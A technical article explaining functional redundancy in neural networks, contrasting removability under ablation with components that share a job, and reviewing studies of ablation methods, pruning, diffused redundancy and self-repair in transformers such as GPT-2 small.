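# Functional redundancy in neural networks and what removal without loss shows about it

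## Components, ablation and the claim in dispute

A neural network has functional redundancy when some of its parts do work that other parts also do. Researchers look for redundancy mainly by disabling one part of a trained network and comparing the network's average error on a set of inputs before and after. If the error doesn't change, they usually conclude that the part was redundant.

The verdict is ambiguous. It may mean only that the network performed as well without the part on those inputs, which the experiment shows directly. It may also mean that another part does the same job, which is harder to infer because the experimenter altered only one part. The difference matters particularly in interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, and in pruning, which deletes parts of networks to make them smaller and cheaper to run.

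### The parts of a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through many simple steps, which are determined by adjustable numbers called weights. Its smallest unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is an average error over a set of inputs. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and its error is larger the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

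Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token of the text. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back in. Some of the additions come from attention heads, which score other positions in the text for their relevance to the current one and copy over a mixture of their contents, weighted by those scores. The other additions come from blocks of neurons that work on one position at a time.

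Since the heads of a layer run in parallel and their outputs simply add up, an experimenter can take one out and leave its neighbours as they were. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, write the stream at a given layer as

$$z(x) = r(x) + g_1 c_1(x) + g_2 c_2(x) + \dots + g_H c_H(x)$$

where $c_i(x)$ is what head $i$ adds on input $x$, $r(x)$ is everything else in the stream, and $g_i$ is a gate. In the intact network every gate stands at 1, and setting $g_i$ to 0 removes head $i$. Later layers then receive a changed stream, and they may respond to the change.

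A component is any part of a network that an experimenter can intervene on separately, such as a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a chosen set of weights.

### Three kinds of ablation

Closing a gate is one form of ablation, which means replacing a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its output on another input drawn at random.

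An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose a network predicts a number by adding one neuron's contribution to the contribution of everything else. On four inputs the neuron contributes 4, 5, 5 and 6, and the intact network is exactly right each time, so its loss (here the average squared error) is 0.

| Ablation | Value in place of 4, 5, 5, 6 | Squared error on each input | Loss |
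|---|---|---|---|
| None | unchanged | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 16, 25, 25, 36 | 25.5 |
| Mean | 5 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| Resample | one of the four values, at random | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 on average | 1 |

The neuron carries information about the input only in how far its value lies above or below 5. Mean ablation removes only that information. Zero ablation also removes the constant 5, which the rest of the sum depends on, and that accounts for nearly all of the 25.5. Resampling sometimes supplies a 6 where the right value was 4, which is worse than supplying the mean. An experimenter who accepts a rise of 0.6 would find the neuron removable by mean ablation but not by zero ablation or resampling.

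Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the two sources of damage. The first is deletion, the loss of the information that the component carried. They call the second spoofing, in which the replacement value carries misleading information, so that later layers compute as if the input had been different or end up in a state that never arose in training. To minimize spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage. In the invented case that constant is the mean, 5, but in a real network it need not be. They tested the attention heads and neuron blocks of GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". For the median component, the damage under the best constant was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation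 and 17.7% of that under resampling. Since all four methods delete the same information, most of the damage measured with the three standard methods came from the replacement value.

The choice of replacement value matters less for some networks than for others. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), ablated a random half of the neurons in the attention layers of several models. In OPT 1.3B, a language model from Meta, the loss rose from 2.24 to 3.09 under mean ablation and 3.19 under zero ablation. The two losses are close because most of these neurons have values spread evenly around zero, so their mean is near zero. Resampling raised the loss to between 4.26 and 4.89, but the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, which is harsher than drawing them from ordinary inputs.

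A poor choice of replacement mostly makes ablation understate redundancy. Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input does less damage, on average, than the best constant. A component that is harmless to remove under zero, mean or resample ablation is therefore also harmless to remove under the best constant. When removal under one of these methods does cause damage, the badly chosen replacement may be responsible.

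### One component or two

With these pieces in place, the two readings of "redundant" can take an exact form. Let $f$ be the network, $f^{\setminus i}$ the same network with component $i$ ablated, $D$ a finite dataset, and $L_D$ the average loss over $D$. Component $i$ is removable, on $D$ and within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

$$\left| L_D(f^{\setminus i}) - L_D(f) \right| \le \varepsilon$$

An ablation that meets this condition is a loss-neutral removal. The loss may compare the network's outputs with the correct answers, as in training, or with the outputs of the intact network, as Li and Janson prefer. The second choice is stricter in one respect, because if an ablation corrects a mistake on one input and causes an equal mistake on another, it counts both changes as damage. When the loss is measured against the correct answers, the two changes cancel out.

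A shared job is a relation, and its formula needs a second component $j$. Write $F_x(u, v)$ for the network's output on input $x$ when component $i$ delivers the value $u$ and component $j$ delivers $v$. Let $a_i(x)$ and $a_j(x)$ be the values that the two normally deliver, and $r_i$ and $r_j$ replacement values without information. Then $i$ and $j$ share a job over a range of inputs $X$ if

$$F_x(a_i(x),\, r_j) = F_x(r_i,\, a_j(x)) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X$$

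and if this common output differs, on at least some inputs, from $F_x(r_i, r_j)$, the output with both silenced. In words: $i$ working alone gets the rest of the network to the same result as $j$ working alone, and the result is one that the network does not reach without either. The extra condition is there to exclude two components that do nothing, which would otherwise count as sharing a job. In practice one would ask for near equality. One could also ask for more than equal outputs, since people disagree about what it takes for two things to have the same function.

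The first formula contains no $j$. It contains a dataset and a tolerance, and changing either may change the answer for the same component. The second formula contains no loss, and its range $X$ may include inputs that nobody has collected. Deriving the second from the first requires further premises. Whether someone who calls a component "redundant" must supply those premises depends on what the word means, and there are two positions on that.

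### Redundancy as removability

The clearest defence of defining redundancy as removability comes from a discussion under a forum post by Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher. The post, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023), re-examines a method that searches a language model's activations, without labelled examples, for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. A direction is a set of coefficients for a weighted sum of activations, and a classifier built on such a sum is a linear probe. Roger found at least 20 directions at right angles to one another, most of them about as accurate as the first. Deleting the first from the activations of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, lowered the next probe's accuracy only from 92% to 91%. Deleting the direction that runs from the average false statement to the average true one lowered accuracy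 to about 50%, the level of guessing. That one direction contained all the information a linear probe could use, and Roger concluded that the 20 good directions did not reflect any "intrinsic redundancy" in the data.

A commenter (Alex Mennen, judging by another reader's remark) objected with the example of a list of numbers that each equal the same quantity plus a little noise. Deleting their average destroys all information about the quantity, but the commenter considered the list highly redundant because each number is almost a complete copy of the quantity. Roger conceded that his definition had not been generous and distinguished two kinds of redundancy. "Correlation redundancy" is high when many directions each carry the information, and "ablation redundancy" is high when no single deletion removes all of it. When told that the second was not redundancy at all, he cited the Lexico dictionary,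 which defines "redundant" as "able to be omitted without loss of meaning or function", and wrote that ablation redundancy was therefore the normal kind.

The exchange was about directions that a probe finds, and Roger used the definition to deny redundancy, but the definition also applies to neurons and heads. It fits ordinary usage too. A line of a computer program that never runs is called redundant, even though it does no work that another line could duplicate. On this view, a researcher who finds that removing a component leaves the loss unchanged, and calls the component redundant, is restating the measurement and has no inference to defend.

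The position matters in practice because of pruning. Engineers prune networks to save memory and computation, as Pochinkov and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work, and removing whole neurons and heads can often greatly reduce the number of parameters. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which many heads or larger units of a transformer could be removed with little loss of performance. An engineer who wants a smaller model needs to know that it still performs. Deleting a head frees the same amount of memory whether another head duplicated it or it never did anything. The budget determines the tolerance and the dataset represents the expected use, so the removability formula already contains everything the engineer has to decide.

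### Redundancy as a relation

The commenter's argument against this was partly algebraic. If the quantity to recover is a linear function of the activations, $v \cdot x + c$, then a linear probe can recover nothing about it once the direction $\Sigma v$ is deleted, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the data. This holds however many near-copies of the quantity the activations contain. Whether information survives every deletion of a single direction therefore depends on whether the quantity is linear in the activations.

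The other part was a counterexample in which a deletion does no harm even though nothing duplicates what was deleted. Let $x$ and $y$ be independent standard normal variables, and let the quantity to be estimated be $x^2 + y^2$, which has mean 2. A probe that has only $x$ can improve on a constant guess of 2 by estimating $x^2 + 1$. If $x$ is deleted, a probe that has only $y$ does equally well with $y^2 + 1$. Performance has not dropped, but the contribution of $x^2$ is lost, because $y$ is independent of $x$ and carries no information about it.

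How widely this result applies depends on what uses the activations. The expected squared error is 4 with neither coordinate, 2 with either one and 0 with both. Deleting $x$ therefore does not increase the error only if the probe is confined to one direction at a time. If a network's later layers used both coordinates, the deletion would raise the error from 0 to 2, and its loss would reflect the increase. The example settles the question for probes confined to one direction, but claims about ablation inside a network need separate examples.

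In a recent paper on components, Chen and colleagues call importance (the effect of removing or perturbing a component) and similarity (the resemblance of parameters, activations or representations) "indirect proxies" for redundancy. They argue that two intermediate states of the computation are redundant when both produce similar responses in the rest of the network, even if the states look nothing alike. Whether two states are redundant can depend on the input. Redundancy can also be one-way, since head $j$ may be able to replace head $i$ but not the reverse, so this relation is looser than the symmetrical one in the formula above.

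Chen and colleagues mainly object that measuring importance by removal misses redundancy. A head whose removal does damage looks indispensable, although another head, suitably scaled, might have repaired the damage. Their own measure is the fraction of the damage that a substitute repairs, and they compute it only where the damage exceeds a threshold. It therefore gives no score to heads whose removal does no damage, which an engineer would call redundant without hesitation. The paper is good evidence that removal effects and substitutability are different quantities, but it does not establish what a harmless removal shows about the other components, which is the question in dispute.

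The choice between the two positions may matter little to an engineer with a fixed use in mind, but it matters more to anyone who relies on the verdict elsewhere. Li and Janson describe interpretability research as aiming to make models intelligible enough for people to monitor their behaviour and predict their failures. Suppose a researcher drops a component from an explanation because removing it did not reduce performance on the sample, but the component has a function that the sample did not test. The explanation will lack that function, and predictions based on it will go wrong. A model pruned of the component will fail on inputs that need the function. A safety check can also go wrong when a second component takes over from the one removed. If an auditor disables a component suspected of producing some dangerous behaviour and finds the behaviour unchanged, the auditor may clear the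 component even though it was producing the behaviour until it was disabled.

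## Why unchanged loss and a shared job do not imply each other

The inference from a harmless removal to a shared job has four steps, although researchers seldom write them out:

1. Removing component A leaves the loss unchanged.
2. So the network still does everything that A did for the output.
3. So something else in the network does it.
4. So some component B does the same job as A.

A claim of redundancy requires only the first line if "redundant" means removable, but all four if it means a shared job. Each of the four can fail for a separate reason.

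### What stands in for the removed component

Whether removing A leaves the loss unchanged can depend on the value that replaces A's output. The most lenient standard is the least damaging constant, which Li and Janson call optimal ablation and define as

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \ell\big(f_A(x, a),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here $f_A(x, a)$ is the network's output on input $x$ with A held at $a$, and $\ell$ measures how far that output is from the intact output $f(x)$. The search for $a^*$ starts at A's average and shifts the constant in small steps that lower the loss. If A feeds into the output through a fixed linear function and $\ell$ is the squared difference, the average is already the best constant. In a nonlinear network, the average can be a very poor choice.

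Their example shows why the choice matters. A classifier has two possible inputs and uses only A to tell them apart. If it merely lost A's information, it should give each answer a probability of one half, and the penalty would be $\log 2$, about 0.69. If A instead takes the value that belongs to the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong answer and the penalty is infinite. They measured a smaller gap of the same kind in GPT-2-small, where zero ablation did nearly 17 times as much damage as optimal ablation, averaged over the components.

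The same neurons can look important under one method and removable under another. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked 12 neurons in the small language model Qwen3-0.6B because setting them to zero affected its answers to ten questions about capital cities. Zeroing all 12 cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. Their activations had a median size of 2.53 and typically varied by only 0.12 from question to question. The model needed a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular capital.

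The 12 neurons are removable by the standard of mean ablation or resampling, but something still has to supply the constant. In the experiment, the replacement value supplies it from outside the network. An engineer who deleted the neurons outright would have to add the constant back, for instance to a later layer's fixed offset. So a harmless mean ablation doesn't guarantee that anything else in the network does what A did.

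The experiment was small, and selecting neurons by the effect of zeroing them favours neurons of this sort. In a further experiment with two-part questions, Yavuz found neurons for which values from other questions did about as much damage as zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also reports that zero ablation and mean ablation broadly agree for neuron circuits, the sets of neurons that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. The drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.80 to 0.98 across those circuits. The largest disagreements included circuits in two Llama models, whose necessity scores were 0.36 and 0.39 under mean ablation but 0.49 and 0.48 under zero ablation. Because the methods can disagree about a particular circuit even when they agree overall, a claim that a component is removable should specify the method of removal.

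### Components with nothing to replace

Removing A can leave the loss unchanged and still harm performance on some inputs, because the dataset may lack the inputs that need A, or gains on other inputs may offset the harm. Even if the output without A were exactly the same on every possible input, it wouldn't follow that something else does A's work, because A may not have been doing any.

Consider a network that computes

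$$y = 1 \cdot B + 0 \cdot A, \qquad B = x, \quad A = x^2$$

A responds to every input, and a probe could read the size of $x$ from it. But A's outgoing weight is zero, so $y$ equals $x$ whatever value A takes. The network "still does everything that A did for the output" only because A contributed nothing to the output, and no other component has taken over any of A's work.

A unit's activity is a poor guide to whether the network uses the unit. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested this on four image classifiers. They sorted each layer's units into 16 equal groups by how strongly they distinguished one class of image from the rest and how active they were overall. Linear probes identified the class best from the most selective groups, but deleting most of those groups had little effect on the network's recognition of the class. Deleting units that were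 both selective and highly active did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, deleting such a group lowered the correct class, "bookcase", by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking.

The deletions could be harmless either because later layers ignore the information in those units or because they get the same information from other units. Probe accuracy and ablation damage for the group alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

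*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studies a language model whose units compute approximate logical operations. One unit's activity separates function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words. Ablating that unit's contribution changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). The layer's output also has a direction that separates the two kinds of words, and deleting that whole direction raised the loss 148 times as much as deleting a random direction of equal size. The paper attributes the harmless ablation to "redundancy, not irrelevance", because training has spread the feature over many units.

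The large effect of the direction is good evidence that later layers use the distinction between function words and content words, but weaker evidence about the single unit. The experiment would give the same two results if other units carried the distinction and this one contributed almost nothing. To show that a component does a job that others can cover, an experimenter needs a condition in which the component itself makes a difference, such as when the others are absent.

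### Cover from several components at once

Suppose now that A does real work and that other components do cover for it. The last step can still fail, because the cover may come from many components together. Let $s$ be a signal that is either 0 or 1, and let the correct output be $s$. Component A delivers $s$, five smaller components $B_1$ to $B_5$ each deliver $s/4$, and a later layer adds up the six values and caps the total at 1. When $s$ is 0 the output is always 0. When $s$ is 1, zero ablation has these effects:

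| Components removed | Total before the cap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1 |
| A | 1.25 | 1 |
| A and any one B | 1 | 1 |
| A and any two Bs | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All five Bs | 1 | 1 |
| A and any four Bs | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All six | 0 | 0 |

A can be removed without loss because of the Bs, but no single B does the same job as A. One B alone produces 0.25, while A alone produces 1. The formal definition of a shared job also excludes every pair of A and one B, because it requires the output to change when both are silent, and here the output stays at 1.

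The inference holds if B can be a set of components, but its conclusion is then weaker. The five Bs together share a job with A, since the set alone and A alone both produce 1. In a large network, however, the set that makes up for A's removal might be much of a layer and might differ from one input to the next, so knowing that some set does A's job would not help a researcher locate that job.

When optimal ablation of a component does almost no damage, the safer conclusion is that the network does not need that component's information while the other components work. Li and Janson go further and treat near-zero damage as confirming that the component provides no relevant information for the task. In the example, zero ablation of A is harmless, so replacing A's output with the best constant can do no worse. But A does provide the information that the output needs, and would be enough by itself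 if all five Bs failed.

A group of six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, behaves similarly. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found it while looking for neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions, in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. The six neurons are in six different layers, and after the article "an" the group promotes words that begin with a vowel. The researchers took 100 texts on which the group as a whole had passed their tests of importance, switched off nearly all the other neurons in the same blocks, and tried all 64 combinations of the six being on or off. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities agree and grows as they move apart.

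With all six neurons working, the divergence from the intact model's predictions was 0.06. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07, while removing all six raised it to 4.56. The strongest neuron alone brought it down to 0.68, lower than any of the other five did alone. Removing that neuron still had as little effect as removing any other, because the remaining five together compensated for its loss. Two of them were enough to bring the divergence to about 0.2. Shilov and colleagues describe this as "redundant voting" among neurons with unequal and partly interchangeable contributions. The pattern did not hold in another of their groups, which copies words from earlier in the text. Removing one particular neuron from that group raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

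The same problem arises when the removed component is a direction in a layer's activations. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted the directions that a linear probe had found and then fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested, even when all the directions used by the first probe were gone. (Roger's fall to chance level came from deleting a different direction, the one between the averages of the two classes.) An unchanged task score after such a deletion can't show that the model didn't need the information, because the information is still in the layer. Jiang also repeatedly fitted a probe and deleted the directions it used, then compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random dimensions. This test showed that most of the task performance depended on representations that had seemed inert. However, the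 method finds only information that a linear probe can read.

### Shared jobs without removability

The reverse inference, from a shared job to a harmless removal, fails as well. Let

$$y = A + B, \qquad A = B = \frac{x}{2}$$

and let the correct output be $x$. The two components do exactly the same job. Either one alone produces $x/2$, and without both the output is 0. But removing either halves the output. On the inputs 2 and 4, zeroing A gives 1 and 2 instead, with squared errors of 1 and 4 and a loss of 2.5. Optimal ablation doesn't rescue removability either. The best constant for A is its average, 1.5, which gives outputs of 2.5 and 3.5 and a loss of 0.25. A researcher who removed components one at a time would class both as necessary and miss the fact that they are identical.

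Whether a copy can be removed without loss depends on how the rest of the network combines the copies. If A and B each supplied all of $x$, for positive $x$, and the next layer took the larger of the two, either could be removed without loss. A transformer's residual stream adds contributions, so exact copies in it behave like the halves unless a later layer flattens the total, as the cap at 1 did in the earlier example.

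Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021) drew a related distinction in *Frivolous Units*. They call units prunable if the network's output hardly changes without them. They call a unit redundant if its activity is a linear combination (a weighted sum) of the activities of other units in the same layer. To prove that either property can occur without the other, they widen a network without changing what it computes. For a single original unit with activity $x$ and outgoing weight 1, their constructions reduce to the first three rows below. The last row is the pair of half-copies, with the halving moved into the weights.

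| Activity of the added unit | Outgoing weights (original, added) | Output without the original | Output without the added unit | Added unit prunable? | Added unit redundant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1, 0 | 0 | $x$ | Yes | Yes |
| $v$, uncorrelated with $x$ | 1, 0 | 0 | $x$ | Yes | No |
| $x$ | 5.5, −4.5 | $-4.5x$ | $5.5x$ | No | Yes |
| $x$ | 0.5, 0.5 | $0.5x$ | $0.5x$ | No | Yes |

The weights 5.5 and −4.5 come from a general method that Casper and colleagues call weight balancing. If the original weight is $\theta$, the two copies have weights $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta + b)$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - b)$, which always add up to $\theta$. With $\theta = 1$, as in the table, $b = 0$ gives the half-copies, $b = 1$ gives the idle copy of the first row, and $b = 10$ gives 5.5 and −4.5. Once $b$ is above 1, increasing it makes removing either copy more damaging.

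The weight-balanced units also fail the test for a shared job. Their activities are identical, but one alone produces $5.5x$ and the other $-4.5x$. The idle copy fails too. It is removable and its activity exactly matches a working unit's, but its weight is 0, so it produces nothing alone. Showing that a unit is removable and that another unit has the same activity therefore doesn't show that the two do the same thing for the network.

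Similarity is also a weak guide to whether one component can replace another in trained transformers. Chen and colleagues ranked possible substitutes for a component by similarity and by how well each could actually replace it. Across 861 such rankings, the average correlation between the two orderings was 0.009 when similarity was measured by the components' contributions, 0.018 by their attention patterns and −0.005 by their parameters, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A gradient-based estimate of importance did better, but its correlation was still low, at 0.24.

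Linear redundancy guarantees that a smaller network can compute the same thing on the data in question. To build it, an engineer deletes the redundant unit and adds its outgoing weight, suitably scaled, to the weights of the units that reproduce it. With the half-copies, this means deleting one and doubling the weight of the other. This procedure changes the weights of the remaining units, whereas ablation leaves them as they were.

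Casper and colleagues then measured how the numbers of prunable and redundant units change as networks grow. They trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter to four times the standard, along with small networks on artificial data. To measure prunability, they ablated random units and estimated how many could be removed before 20% of the network's answers changed. To measure redundancy, they took the number of units in a layer and subtracted the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance in its activity. If the number of each kind grew only in proportion to width, it would double each time the width doubled.

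On ImageNet, each doubling of width multiplied the number of prunable units by 3.15 to 3.86, depending on the architecture, and the number of redundant units by 1.79 to 2.20. On CIFAR-10, the factors were 1.97 to 2.69 for prunable units and 2.21 to 2.59 for redundant ones. In otherwise identical AlexNets, increasing the width added mainly prunable units when the initial weights had a small spread, and mainly redundant units when the spread was larger.

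These results show that one property can occur without the other in trained networks as well as constructed ones. They don't show which units have which property. The pruning test removes many units at random and allows one answer in five to change. In convolutional networks, where a unit applies the same filter at every position in the image, the pruning test also counts each position as a separate unit, while the redundancy test counts the whole filter as one. High values on both measures therefore can't establish that particular units are prunable because others duplicate them.

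Other definitions of redundancy don't involve removal. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (Bi, Zhu and Calhoun, 2025) defines it as the distance between the joint distribution of several variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. By this definition, two half-copies are highly redundant even though neither can be removed without loss. An idle unit whose activity is independent of all the others adds no redundancy, yet it can be removed without loss.

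*Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) defines redundancy as the share of a representation's dimensions beyond its intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe the data. In the Pythia language models, the lists of numbers that represent tokens are between about 90% and 98% redundant by this measure. This doesn't mean one could delete nine tenths of the numbers. For example, points on a circle have two coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of one, because the angle alone is enough to identify a point. They are 50% redundant by this measure, but deleting either coordinate would make some of them impossible to tell apart.

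### Diffused redundancy

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) present evidence that large parts of a layer are dispensable. They studied ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, whose last layer before the output has 2,048 neurons. A linear probe trained on a random 20% of these neurons classified CIFAR-10 images with an accuracy within 5% of that of a probe trained on the full layer. Different random picks gave nearly the same accuracy, so they call the redundancy "diffused", meaning that no special subset holds the information.

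The share of neurons that can be removed from a layer varies with the task and the layer's width. To keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy, Nanda and colleagues could drop 90% of the neurons for CIFAR-10, but only 50% for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 20% for a set of flower species. When they trained a version of ResNet50 with just eight neurons in that layer, they needed more than 90% of them. Where accuracy fell, a few classes accounted for most of the drop, which an average over classes can hide.

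The ResNet50 experiment trained a new probe on each subset of neurons, so it shows that many subsets contain much the same information. It doesn't show that the layer's original reader, with its weights fixed, would perform as well on a fifth of the neurons. In the half-copy network, for example, removing B halves the output, even though a new probe on A alone would learn to double A and recover $x$ perfectly.

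The same distinction may explain an apparent conflict over dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Li and Janson expect dropout to make networks share computation more redundantly among their components. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet50s with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8 and found that the rate made almost no difference to diffused redundancy. But their probes measure where information is available. Dropout could leave that unchanged and still change how much the network's own later layers depend on each source.

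Other studies report similar findings in language models and in networks without a new probe. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) reports that BERT, an early language model from Google, maintained its performance after many of its dimensions were removed. That paper also involved further training, and its claim applies to a well-chosen set of dimensions, not a random one.

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) comes closer to a test of removal. It describes an experiment that kept a random chunk of the neurons in the last hidden layer of wide image classifiers and set the rest to zero. Above a certain size, a chunk of $w$ neurons performed about as well as a complete network trained with a layer of that width. In both cases, the gap between the error and its lowest attainable level shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{w}$.

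By that rule, removing one neuron from a layer of 512 raises the excess error by about 0.1%, which is within almost any tolerance. Keeping only 128 of the 512 doubles the excess error. The typical error of an average over $w$ independent noisy measurements shrinks at the same rate, and none of those measurements is a spare for another. Each improves the result slightly, so the added error becomes noticeable only when many are dropped.

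## When other components make up for what was removed

In the small examples above, the remaining components produced the same values after a removal as before it. In a deep network they often don't, because later components take the outputs of earlier ones as input. A removal changes those inputs, and the later components' outputs may then change in a way that restores part of the original output within the same forward pass (a single run from input to output). This is called self-repair, and it can keep the loss nearly unchanged even when the removed component was contributing a good deal. If another component's contribution also grows, an experimenter may conclude that it has taken over the removed component's function.

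### Name movers and their backups

The best-known case comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences in which two names appear and one is then repeated as the giver of something, the kind of sentence Li and Janson later used. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so they call the task indirect object identification. Before it computes probabilities, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Wang and colleagues subtracted the repeated name's logit from the right name's. Over 100,000 sentences this margin averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

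They used path patching to find the heads that write the answer. They took one head's output from a version of the sentence with three unrelated names and inserted it into the run on the original sentence. This output could reach the logits only by routes that passed through no other attention head. A large fall in the margin shows that the head itself pushes up the right name and does not just pass information to other heads.

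The three heads that stood out were 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. Wang and colleagues call them name movers because they attend mainly to the right name and copy whatever name they attend to. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to the same name but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues call these negative name movers and speculate that they protect the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

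Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that had unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which looks for heads that become important only once others are gone, reports a change of 0.28 from a margin of 2.57, or about 11%, for the same three heads. The margins before removal also differ between the two papers, presumably because the sentences were different. In both measurements, most of the margin remained without the heads that had seemed mainly responsible for it.

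Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching in the damaged model to find out what was now producing the answer. The main contributors were now heads that had made only a slight positive contribution before. The researchers kept the eight with an effect above 2% that belonged to no other group, a choice they describe as arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. Only four of the eight closely resemble the name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, and the last two attend mainly to the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

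The negative name movers also suppressed the correct name less after the removal, and head 10.7 even began to promote it. The remaining margin therefore came from both stronger promotion of the correct name and weaker suppression of it.

### Self-repair in other models and on ordinary text

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had taught the model to cope with missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same kind of response in a model trained without dropout. They gave factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" to a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

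For each layer, they compared its direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer's output is replaced with its output on other prompts (15 per test). For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because ablating a layer also removes input that later layers may use.

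When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later neuron blocks had been lowering the answer's logit and now lowered it less. On average, the recovery was only partial. They named the effect after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

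McGrath and colleagues also point out that the measurement doesn't show whether layer 20 replaces only layer 18's push on the answer or also supplies features that other layers would have taken from layer 18. They think experiments with several ablations at once would be needed to tell these possibilities apart. The two layers share a job only if layer 20 does both, because a component's job includes everything the rest of the network gets from it.

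Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead and measured the result on the general text used for training, including a million tokens for the model Pythia-1B. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and its replacement adds about 0, then $\Delta\text{DE}$ is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

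Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers, across several model families and sizes. On average it restored only part of what was lost, and the amount varied so much that Rushing and Nanda warn against summarizing it as a percentage. For the same head, the rest of the network might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the head had contributed on another, where the model did better without the head.

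### Normalization and erasure

Some of the recovery involved no responding head or neuron at all. In Pythia-1B, even heads in the last layer showed self-repair, although nothing comes after them except the final normalization. That step divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and all the remaining contributions grow. For a head in the last layer, Rushing and Nanda derive

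$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.2 and the second is −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda checked the ratio for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Across many heads and models, they estimate that normalization contributes roughly 30%. They describe this figure once as a share of a head's direct effect and once as an upper estimate of normalization's share in self-repair, and they treat it only as an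 indication.

The second mechanism is anti-erasure. Some later neurons partly cancel what an earlier head writes, and removing the head also ends the cancellation. If the head adds $x$ to a logit and a neuron responds by adding $-0.7x$, the two together add $0.3x$. Removing the head therefore lowers the logit by only $0.3x$, and the other $0.7x$ counts as self-repair under the definition. A few neurons can account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the strongest responder among the 11,008 neurons in the last layer made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible vary from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest responders on more than 16% of the tokens.

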